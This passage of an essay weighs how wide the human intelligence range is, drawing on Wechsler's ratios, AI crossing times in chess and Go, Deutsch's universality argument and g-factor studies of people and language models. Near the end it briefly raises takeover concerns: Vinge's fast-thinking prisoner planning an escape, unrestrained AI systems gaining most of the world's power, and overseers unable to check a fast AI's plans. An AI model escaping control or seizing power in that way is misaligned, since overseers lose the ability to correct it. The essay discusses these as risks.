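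The shape of a distribution of individual output could in principle reveal its cause, but in practice the shapes are hard to tell apart. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, sort these distributions into four types and match each with a different process that generates it. 80,000 Hours warns that many papers claim a power law, in which a few people account for an enormous share of the output, when a log-normal distribution usually fits better. Shockley's multiplication produces a log-normal distribution.

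### Wechsler's ratios

The psychologist David Wechsler collected the main evidence on the other side in his 1935 book *The Range of Human Capacities*. According to Stephenson's (1936) review, Wechsler searched the literature for usable measurements of human bodies and abilities and found about ninety large studies, on groups of 200 to nearly 100,000 people. For each, he divided the value for the second-highest person in a thousand by the value for the second-lowest. He left out the highest and lowest because a single freak case could distort the result.

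| Measure | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning a hard substitution test | 3.81 |

Two of these ratios mean little, because IQ and ordinary temperature scales have no true zero. The rest are small. If card-sorting speed followed a bell curve, a ratio of 2.5 would imply a standard deviation of about 15% of the average, and even a person six standard deviations above average would be less than twice as fast as a typical one. This is only a rough guide, since Wechsler pointed out that very few of his measurements follow a bell curve.

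Wechsler concluded that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a superior person, but that this difference leads to vast differences in what they achieve. Shockley later showed how that could happen with his model of hurdles.

Stephenson admired the book but doubted that the small ratios would hold for purely mental work. About 400 students a year took a timed intelligence test for entry to University College London. By his figures, the second-lowest and second-highest in a thousand scored 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. He thought a longer exam with more questions would increase the ratio, because the weakest students would still answer almost nothing. He concluded that the ratio depends on the unit chosen. His objection is sound, and it also applies to the Putnam.

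Wechsler's method also leaves out many of the people this argument is about, because it takes the ratio between the second-highest and second-lowest person in a thousand. That excludes anyone as rare as Einstein and most of the severely impaired people who extend the range down to zero in AI Impacts' account.

A more recent calculation tries to express the range in the units of AI development. The pseudonymous tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, starts from the number of neurons in the human cortex, which has a standard deviation of up to 17%. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) Brain volume, a fair proxy for that number, accounts for perhaps 5% of the variance in intelligence test scores. If neurons had to account for all of it, their standard deviation would have to be 1/√0.05, or 4.47, times as large, which is 76%. The best of ten billion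 people, 6.5 standard deviations above the mean, would then have

1 + 6.5 × 0.76 = 5.9

times the average number of "effective neurons". A language model with six times as many parameters needs about 36 times as much computing to train well, slightly less than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. On this estimate the whole distance from an ordinary person to a historic genius is less than one generation of models.

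The bell curve in this calculation can't be right at the lower end, because it implies that about 9% of people have fewer than zero neurons. A log-normal distribution with the same relative spread avoids this problem, but it puts the genius about 80 times above the median person instead of six, and raises the computing needed from 36 times to about 6,500 times. A commenter on the post raised the question of whether the causes of intelligence add up, which would produce a bell curve, or multiply, which would produce a log-normal distribution. tickybob answered that test scores follow a bell curve, and another commenter replied that test publishers deliberately give them that shape. So the same data are compatible with both a fairly narrow human range and a very wide one.

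### How long machines took to cross the human range

If the human range were narrow, one might expect machines to have crossed it quickly. The blogger Scott Alexander once thought they had, but Grace's longer records, which start with programs at the level of human beginners, changed his mind. In his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he recalls being impressed by the history of Go. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one.

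Chess has the longest record. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program that Alex Bernstein wrote in 1957 played at an Elo rating of about 800, a beginner's level. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human had reached by 2020. By these dates, machines took 49 years to cross the human range. (Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would make it 40, but winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating.) The starting point is uncertain because the 1957 rating comes from a graph without a source, and another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950.

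Bernstein's program, the first that could play a complete game, played like a beginner, so machines apparently reached that level as soon as they could play chess at all. The best programs then gained an average of 43 Elo points a year as they climbed through the human range. Over the next 14 years they gained about 47 a year, so there is no sign that the pace changed when they passed the best humans.

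AI also took decades to cross the human range in Go and draughts. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that programs were better than beginners by 1987 and better than everyone in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, so the crossing took more than 30 years. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts with a program that Arthur Samuel of IBM showed on television in 1956. Nobody recorded how well it played, so the study infers its level, partly from a reported 15-point rise in IBM's share price. The study ends the crossing in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. The crossing therefore took about 38 years, or at least 33 with a more cautious starting date.

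In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) estimates that AI took about 21 years to go from novice to high professional level at the video game. StarCraft came out in 1998, and programmers told him that it had been possible from the start to write a bot that beats a novice. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional, five games to nil. This level isn't superhuman. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) reports that a later version could defeat 99.8% of human players, which still left some who were better.

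In limit poker, where bet sizes are fixed, programs took 18 years to cross only the upper part of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates the first better-than-average program to 1997 and an unbeatable one to 2015.

The exception is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that programs took only three years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one. A program had five guesses at what each photograph showed. Both human levels are based on very few people. The untrained level is 19%, the median error rate of five people, who were the researchers and their friends. The trained level is 5.1%, the error rate of the better of two people who had studied the categories.

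*AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the same 5.1% as average human performance and says programs reached a superhuman level only in 2017, when their error rate was half that. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object to comparisons like these because a baseline from a narrow group can make "human level" misleading. They propose calibrating test questions against the world's population.

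### What a crossing time measures

The time AI takes to cross the human range depends on the speed of research as well as the width of the range, and that speed has varied enormously. Chess programs took 49 years and image classifiers took three, but this doesn't mean the human range in chess is 16 times as wide. Samuel developed his draughts program largely alone, while AlphaGo and AlphaStar were built by a corporate laboratory. From 2010, teams from around the world competed in an annual ImageNet contest, and by then they had fast graphics chips to work with.

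The search method affects how fast chess programs improve as much as spending does. A commenter on Alexander's essay pointed out that the early programs examined every possible sequence of moves, which good human players never do. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so searching one move further ahead this way takes 35 times as much computing. If computing power doubles every two years, gaining that extra move takes about ten years. Programmers found ways to skip hopeless lines, which roughly halves the wait. The slow, steady rise of chess programs may therefore reflect the computing this kind of search requires more than the distance between human players.

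Nearly all of these tasks are also games. AI Impacts says that slow crossings may be less common elsewhere and that it had not properly examined arithmetic, among other things. Arithmetic is an obvious candidate for a fast crossing, since electronic computers outperformed everyone at it before anyone had written a complete chess program.

The records are evidence against the prediction that AI will necessarily pass from village idiot to genius in moments. For decades, programs were better than novices and worse than champions, and people could watch them improve. But the records come from periods when developers had far less money and computing power than they have now, and language models have since crossed the human range on many written tests in a few years.

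### The argument from harmful mutations

Grace thinks people with the same brain design may perform so differently because they carry different numbers of harmful mutations.

Suppose that each child is born with U new mutations that slightly damage the brain, and that in each generation natural selection removes a fraction s of all the damaging mutations in the population. The average number per person, n, stops changing when as many arrive as disappear:

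U = s × n, so n = U/s.

If U is 1 and s is one in a thousand, the average person carries 1,000 harmful mutations. The number varies by chance from person to person, with a standard deviation of about √1,000, or 32. A person with 900 will tend to have a better-working brain than a person with 1,100, although both brains have the same basic design. These numbers are illustrative, but they are close to those in Hsu's rare-variant model.

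The calculation doesn't include the difficulty of designing a better brain, so an engineer can learn little about that difficulty from the human range. The one exception Grace allows would be if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of the next improvement in design.

AI Impacts adds a reason to expect the differences to be noticeable. Selection can remove a harmful mutation only if its carriers do worse, on average, than other people. If mutations keep damaging intelligence, and intelligence hasn't collapsed, then differences in intelligence must have been large enough to affect who survived and had children. We should therefore expect people to vary in ways that matter, however hard it is to design better minds.

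This refutes the argument that AI will cross the human range very quickly because human brains are nearly identical. It gives no support to the opposite argument, that AI will cross slowly because people differ a lot. AI Impacts agrees that we can infer little about the pace of AI progress from human variation alone. It also warns that past crossing times would be a poor guide if AI systems began to improve themselves.

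### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two pictures

Alexander usually likes explanations based on harmful mutations, but he thinks this one doesn't address the main difficulty. Whatever makes people vary, the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. He tries three other ways to reconcile that intuition with Grace's records.

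He first considers that brains didn't evolve to play chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only the game Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it manages a couple of operations a second however fast the computer is. A bad chess player may be using a very powerful brain in a similarly indirect way, while a good player uses more of its real power. If so, the human range should be narrow on tasks that brains did evolve for, such as recognising objects and steering around them. But Alexander's impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best, which suggested a wide range there too. The cars took years to get past that point, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities.

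Alexander's next idea is that machines are never really at a human level. They are far better than us at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and the average happens to fall inside the human range. He finds it surprising that this would happen so often. One of his commenters had the good answer that we only hold contests between people and machines when both have a chance.

The explanation he finds most convincing is that the human range really is immense. He imagines a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the village idiot could be far smarter than any chimpanzee while most of the scale still lies between him and Einstein. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee's 20 and continued at the same rate, it would reach the village idiot seven and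 a half years later and Einstein 37 and a half years after that.

Alexander cites brain size as evidence that the human range is wide. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and he judges this difference to be about the same as that between the smallest of them and a chimpanzee's brain. But by his own figures, the men's brains differ by 450 cubic centimetres, while the smallest is 550 to 775 larger than a chimpanzee's, and brain size explains little of the variation in human intelligence. Alexander also tries the encephalisation quotient, a measure of brain size relative to body size, which is 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger by subtraction, but the step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by division. He doesn't know which to use, and the quotient doesn't establish which difference in intelligence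 is larger, since nobody has shown that equal steps on it are equal steps in intelligence.

A wide human range isn't necessarily reassuring about AI. Alexander reasons that if evolution made humans so much more intelligent than chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence may be easy to increase once a mind has the right basic design. He compares intelligence to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen. He admits that this doesn't match the slow progress chess programs and self-driving cars had made by the time he was writing.

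### Practice and talent

Large gaps in performance often come from training. A thousand years ago most people couldn't read or do written arithmetic, and now most adults can, though their brains are much the same. In 1980 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase reported on a student, Steve Faloon, who practised repeating strings of digits for more than 230 hours. His limit rose from 7 digits to 79, an elevenfold gain within one person and far more than any ratio in Wechsler's table. When they gave him letters instead, he could repeat only about six.

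Wechsler's ratios don't separate practice from talent either. *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, a commentary from the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer's Genetics and Human Agency project, objects that Wechsler used "capacity" to mean what a person can do now. A car boot's capacity is how much luggage it can hold, however much is in it today. An ability test measures the equivalent of the luggage already in the boot, so people with similar scores could differ in potential, and people with very different scores might not.

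Training can't explain all of the differences in ability. The scientists in Shockley's laboratories all had long educations, and nearly everyone who enters the Putnam has studied university mathematics, yet the differences within each group are still very large. Some of these differences come from extra coaching or better jobs, and the Olympiad scores that predict later publications reflect years of preparation as well as talent. None of these sources compares people who had the same training from the start, so they don't show how much of the gap would remain with equal training.

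How quickly an AI might cross the human range depends on whether the gap between novices and experts comes mostly from practice or from talent. A human novice may need ten years of practice to become an expert. If practice makes most of the difference, a machine that learns from experience as well as the novice does could do the same practice much faster, as AlphaZero did in chess, so a wide human range would delay it only briefly. Where the difference comes from talent, more practice won't be enough for a machine with the novice's ability, and its developers will have to build a better learner.

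## The view that no mind could be smarter in kind than humans

People who argue about the width of the human range usually assume that minds far above it are possible. The physicist David Deutsch thinks such minds could be faster than ours and remember more, but could never understand anything that humans cannot. If he is right, the empty stretch to the right of Einstein in Yudkowsky's diagram can only represent more speed and memory.

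### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch set out this view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* and put it more briefly in the essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). The argument has four steps:

1. Thinking is a form of computation, and a universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. Human brains are universal computers.
2. Humans can create new explanations without any fixed limit, so they can understand whatever can be explained at all.
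3. Another mind can therefore exceed a human one only in speed and memory.
4. Technology can give humans as much speed and memory as any other mind has.

To be universal, a computer only has to read and write symbols and follow simple rules about what to do next. A laptop can run games written for an old console by imitating the console's processor one instruction at a time. With enough extra memory, the console could run the laptop's programs in the same way, though a second of the laptop's work might take it days. Alan Turing modeled the first universal machine, which he described in 1936, on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so a patient person with enough paper can also carry out any computation.

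The universality of brains is not enough to show that no mind could be smarter in kind than humans. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that even an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate enough changes to its neurons. In his view, the ape has adequate hardware but lacks the program. If so, a brain can be a universal computer and still be unable to explain anything, and the argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the human program can explain everything.

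Deutsch defends that claim mainly by attacking the alternative. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if we only lack speed or memory, computers can supply them. If we lack something else, he says, part of the world is inexplicable, and believing that is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". This doesn't follow, because Rees was describing a part of nature that some other species might understand, and a chimpanzee's failure to understand physics isn't supernatural.

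He gave Patel a better argument, that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. Mathematicians have done this for some limits by proving that certain statements are undecidable, but nobody has a comparable proof about human understanding. Deutsch admits that his view is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could refute. He also told Naval Ravikant, in *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it. That is fair, but it means his own view is also a conjecture.

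Deutsch thinks that human thought made a jump to universality, as number systems did, and that there is no higher level left to reach. Roman numerals become unmanageable for very large numbers, while ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write any whole number, and no other notation could write more of them. But a notation that covers every whole number may still have no way to write a half, and people who knew only whole numbers wouldn't notice that anything was missing. Human thought may have similar limits that humans don't notice.

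### Differences between people

Patel asked whether the village idiot could have created the theory of quantum computing if he had wanted to. He cited a survey in which 21 to 24% of American adults couldn't do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replied that a difficulty shared by so many people can't come from their brains' hardware. He compared them to an acquaintance of his who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it.

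Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores, he said, correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some unidentified trait that both twins have, and that this treatment might determine their IQs. That's possible, but he had no evidence for it, and he doesn't need it for his argument. Inherited differences in speed and memory could explain the twins' scores, and his theory allows for those. But he would then have to accept that small differences in speed and memory might decide whether a person understands quantum computing within a lifetime.

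It is also unclear where universality begins. If a physicist is a universal explainer and a person with severe brain damage is not, the threshold must lie somewhere between them. Deutsch accepts that hardware matters when a brain is impaired enough, but he doesn't say where the threshold is, or why more of whatever gets a mind past it would make that mind faster but not smarter in kind.

### Pen, paper and working memory

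Some people who share Deutsch's conclusion argue from working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. They think that if no human can fully grasp a concept, it must be too large for working memory, and that pen, paper and computers remove this obstacle. For example, hardly anyone can multiply two twenty-digit numbers in their head, but doing it on paper is only tedious, because no step involves more than a few digits.

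This works for any task that people can divide into small steps, but understanding may be harder to divide. One commenter discussing Deutsch's book imagines teaching semiconductor physics to his kindergarten self. The child could learn each operation with symbols, but he wouldn't know why he was doing any of it, and if he forgot a step he couldn't work it out again. The commenter concludes that such understanding belongs to the person and the pencil together, and that the person alone may have very little of it.

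People get round the limits of working memory by grouping things. Steve Faloon, the student who learned to repeat 79 digits, was a keen runner and remembered many of them as running times. Grouping works only if something short can stand for the whole group. Suppose a theory involves 50 quantities, each of which depends on all the others, and nobody can summarise any smaller set of them. A physicist could write the theory down, have a computer solve the equations, and check every line of the solution, yet never see why it came out as it did. A mind that could hold all 50 quantities at once might find the reason obvious.

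Nobody has shown that there are important ideas too complicated for any human to understand, and a human could hardly produce an example and explain it. Things that look hopelessly complicated often have a good summary. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, but an engineer can usually ignore them and work with temperature and pressure. The 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map is a partial exception, because it relied on a computer to check more than a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand why those cases are sufficient, but no one has ever had all of them in mind at once.

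### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *What Kind of Creatures Are We?* and elsewhere, distinguishes problems, which humans may be able to solve, from mysteries, which lie outside our understanding. *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure* opens with a passage in which he says that if we are part of the organic world, we should expect our abilities to have "fixed scope and limits". The genes that make a human embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. Chomsky thinks minds are similar, because the inborn structure that lets children learn a language so quickly will make other things hard or impossible to learn.

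The philosopher Colin McGinn developed this into a theory he calls cognitive closure. A mind is cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. His main example is consciousness. We learn about our experiences through introspection and about neurons through brain research, but he thinks neither can lead us to the property that connects the two. McGinn doesn't think this property is strange in itself. According to Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)*, a summary he checked in June 2026, consciousness may be biologically simple and still be inaccessible to us. In *Mysterianism Revisited* he complains that the label "mysterian" makes people like him and Chomsky sound like mystics, when a limit on human understanding need not involve the supernatural.

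One argument for closure compares humans with animals. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, a critic of the view, summarizes the argument as saying that a dog will never understand prime numbers, so there are bound to be mysteries for humans too. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Uriah Kriegel object that a dog can't even ask about prime numbers, whereas we can ask how the brain produces consciousness. This objection is weaker than it looks, because being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee that anyone will acquire the concepts needed to answer it. An ancient Greek could ask why the sun shines without having any of the necessary concepts, though later generations did acquire them.

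The philosopher Diana Pérez traces much of McGinn's case for closure to a modular picture of the mind, in which we have separate faculties for separate subjects and may have none for some of them. This picture is hard to reconcile with the history of physics, since humans did not evolve a faculty for quantum theory, yet physicists discovered it and use it to make extremely accurate predictions.

Quantum theory also shows that "understanding" an answer can mean either being able to state it or grasping it intuitively. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue in *Psychological closure does not entail cognitive closure* that we might be able to write down the right answer to a question even if it never makes intuitive sense to us. They think McGinn mistakes the lack of an intuitive grasp for an inability to represent the answer at all. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, add that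 people can combine instruments, notations, computers and one another's expertise in endlessly many ways. They think anyone who declares something a permanent mystery should have to show that no such combination could help.

That is a reasonable demand, and nobody has met it for consciousness or anything else. But in giving this answer, they also defend a weaker claim than Deutsch's. If people can merely represent a theory that another mind finds as natural as we find counting, that mind will probably see further consequences that we miss. Most people would call it smarter, and it would be odd to insist that the two minds differ only in speed.

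### A difference of speed of 32 million years

Suppose that understanding some result takes 10^15 simple steps, and that a person does one step a second without sleeping. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so

10^15 / (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 3.2 × 10^7 years,

or about 32 million years. That is 400,000 lifetimes of 80 years. A person who made only one mistake in a million steps would make a billion mistakes along the way. A modern AI chip can do this many simple arithmetic operations in about a second.

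More people can sometimes make up for a lack of speed. Eight billion people could finish the steps in about 35 hours if the steps were independent of one another, but they would be no faster than one person if each step needed the result of the one before.

Deutsch would say that we should use the chip. For calculations this is a complete answer, since the person who asked for the calculation knows what it was for. It is less convincing if the 10^15 steps consist of a mind forming and testing new concepts, because someone who reads only the conclusion won't have acquired those concepts. Deutsch expects technology to speed up our thinking as well. It might, but the claim that humans can match any mind would then be about what humans could become, and a person with a millionfold brain upgrade is not much of a guide to what people can understand now.

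*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) calls a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". Vinge thought a strongly superhuman mind would be profoundly different, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight in a thousand years. Deutsch can agree that it presumably wouldn't, because he thinks humans create explanations and dogs don't. The example counts against him only if there is another step above us like the one between dogs and humans, which is what he and Vinge disagree about.

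Even Vinge's weaker kind of superhuman mind would be formidable. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. During a guard's one-minute break, the prisoner would have nearly two years to plan. Speed can also determine whether a problem is ever solved. A vaccine that takes a century to arrive can't help people who needed it within a year. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (2010) points out that a society may need a solution to survive, so a problem it can't solve in time may become one it can't solve at all.

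In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist Harry Collins doubts that AI can make genuine scientific discoveries. Yet he accepts that within closed domains, such as games with fixed rules, computers can make discoveries that humans can't, because humans lack the endurance, speed or calculating power. One of his examples is the work on protein folding that recently won a Nobel Prize. In such cases people may understand the result perfectly well and still be unable to get it without the machine.

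Speed helps much less on some problems than on others. A computer that finds the shortest round trip through 20 cities by trying every route must compare about 6 × 10^16 routes. At 10^15 routes a second, this takes a minute. With 25 cities it takes ten years, and with 30 it takes 140 million years. Better methods avoid most of this work, so on such problems a good idea helps more than a millionfold increase in speed. Deutsch could reply that people can learn any such method once someone has found it, but the mind that found it would still have been ahead of us until we learned it.

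### What would follow in practice

Joar Skalse reaches a conclusion close to Deutsch's in *How Smart Are Humans?*, but for a different reason. He suggests that language may account for most of our advantage over other animals, and that an advantage of this kind can't be gained twice. AI systems might then become "AI geniuses, but not AI gods", with most of their superiority coming from speed, memory and the ease of copying them. (Bostrom treats speed and numbers as forms of superintelligence in their own right.)

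Skalse doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because he expects that unrestrained AI systems would come to hold most of the world's power. But he thinks the source of their advantage affects which precautions could work. If AI systems gain ability mainly from chips, memory and data, governments and companies could slow them down by controlling the supply. That would be much harder if a system could keep making itself smarter on the same hardware by finding better algorithms. Developers could also try to make each system safe while it is still roughly at human level, before letting it work with others under rules they set, much as institutions shape a country.

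One commenter objects that a genius running 10,000 times faster on 10,000 times as many processors would be a god for all practical purposes. In a year, 10,000 copies running at that speed would do 100 million years' worth of thinking, though they would need a great deal of hardware and would still have to wait for experiments. Deutsch told Naval that an AGI that copies itself must either share its computer with the copy or pay for another one, so he doesn't expect an explosion in their numbers. He is right that copies need hardware, but companies are already buying chips on an enormous scale, and someone other than the AGI could pay.

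Another commenter thinks that even ordinary improvements in memory and attention would speed up AI research a lot. The commenter's example is ReLU, a simple mathematical function now common in neural networks. A paper in *Nature* described its benefits in 2000, but researchers ignored them for about a decade, and the function became dominant only around 2015. A system that had read every old paper and had time to test their ideas might have avoided that delay. Skalse answers that searching so much material for the right idea is a hard computation, so even a very capable AI would miss things that look obvious afterwards.

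If Deutsch is right, human overseers could in principle understand any plan an AI made, provided that the AI explained it honestly and they had enough time. But an AI running at 10,000 times human speed would do 27 years' worth of human thinking in a day, so the overseers would have to rely on summaries or have other AI systems do the checking.

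## The view that intelligence has no single scale

Yudkowsky, AI Impacts and Deutsch disagree about how minds compare, but each of them ranks minds on something, though Deutsch does so only on speed and memory. Other writers think there is no single scale. They make three different claims, which are easily confused. The first is that a mind has many abilities and no single number can summarise them. The second is that human intelligence is specialised, so it is a mistake to call it "general". The third and most radical is that intelligence isn't a quantity at all.

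The decathlon shows why these claims are separate. Each of a decathlete's ten results is a measured time or distance, but the scoring table that combines them into one total is a convention, so no single total is the correct summary of them. Under the table used in 1984, Jürgen Hingsen and Daley Thompson share a world record of 8,798 points. Under the table that replaced it in 1985, the same performances are worth 8,832 and 8,847, and Thompson holds the record alone.

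### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject what they call the linear model, in which AI progresses from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. But there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to count or weight them. Someone could list kinds of task, choose weights and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible list with other weights would give a very different number.

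Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns. For example, an image classifier that is nearly always right may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. No person would make this mistake, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't think it proves that the system is stupid, just as optical illusions don't prove that people are. By the same reasoning, a language model's above-average score on an IQ test is not evidence that it has the other abilities of a person with that score.

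They also expect people to remain better than AI at some things as long as the two have different designs, but this doesn't follow from their model. Different designs are likely to have different profiles of ability, but an AI could still be better than people at everything, including the things it does worst. A calculator works nothing like a human brain, yet it is better at every kind of arithmetic.

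Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to single numbers also depends on how closely abilities correlate. If the same minds did well at everything, every reasonable set of weights would produce nearly the same ranking. The two accept this, and say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak, but the correlations among people aren't weak.

### The g factor

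In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored high on others. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many populations and with many kinds of test. They call the common factor behind it g, for general intelligence.

To extract such a factor, a statistician gives k tests to a group of people, rescales the scores so that each test has the same spread, and calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. The next step is to find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. This sum is the first principal component, and factor analysis, a related method, usually gives a similar result. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r, all the weights are equal and

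share of the variance = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

If ten tests are unrelated, g explains 10% of the variation in scores, which is no more than any one test contributes. If the correlations between them are all 0.4, g explains 46%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40 to 60% as typical for people. About half the variation is therefore outside g, and two people with the same g can have quite different strengths. But the g factors from different sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so among people the choice of tests matters much less than Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument suggests.

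Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical pattern in test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain the pattern. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the pattern can arise without any such capacity. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, independent abilities and each test draws on a random 400 of them. Any two tests will share about 160, so their correlation is 160/400, or 0.4. The first principal component of ten such tests would account for 46% of the variance, even though no general ability exists.

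Whatever its cause, g describes how people differ from one another, and it doesn't necessarily rank anything else. People with long arms tend to have long legs, so one number for size works well among people. But we couldn't use that number to decide whether a long-armed gibbon is bigger than a long-legged kangaroo. People who can repeat more digits tend to have a higher g, but a phone can store billions of digits without being good at puzzles. Even within one person, memory for digits can improve without related abilities improving. Steve Faloon's training with digits, for example, didn't help him with letters.

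### A common factor among AI models

AI models also have a common factor, usually stronger than the human one. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks.

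Some of this correlation arises because models improve over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at nearly everything, so scores on any two tests will correlate if the sample spans enough years. Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model fell above or below the line. The first component's share dropped from 90% to 77%. Zhu (2026) made a similar adjustment in *One Capability or Many* for models on a 2026 leaderboard, and the leading factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The general factor shrank in both studies but was still by far the largest.

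There also seems to be a second, much smaller dimension. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half the variance in the raw scores behind the group's capabilities index. The second, which is borderline statistically significant, separates models that are good at computer use and office work from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

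Other researchers disagree about how many dimensions there are. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Fewer than a quarter of the possible scores existed, but where the models had benchmarks in common, two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation. In Zhu's data, a standard rule for choosing the number of factors kept only one. Yet three factors predicted a model's score on a left-out benchmark better than one did when using linear methods, which fitted best, while one factor did better with methods based on decision trees. *BenchScope* (2026), which looks inside individual benchmarks, finds that only the first two components are stable when the sample of models changes.

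If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about intelligence, we would expect far more than one or two dimensions. Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for there being so few. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability controls performance on tasks that look unrelated, so developers who improve it improve everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in programming and tool use hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

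Krakauer also cautions that AI models aren't a natural population in the way a group of schoolchildren is, because companies train them on overlapping text, design each to improve on the last, and aim at the same benchmarks. The common factor therefore ranks systems that similar companies built by similar methods for similar customers. AlphaGo, which was superhuman at Go but couldn't attempt anything else, has no sensible place on it. People don't fit on it well either, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had to add further axes to compare them with models.

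### Whether human intelligence is general

People often treat human intelligence as the standard example of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, denies that it is general, and in December 2025 he argued publicly about this with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every computable environment. In Hassabis's view, which is close to Deutsch's, brains are general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

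LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that what a brain could do with unlimited resources is irrelevant, because real brains have little time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They think we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots.

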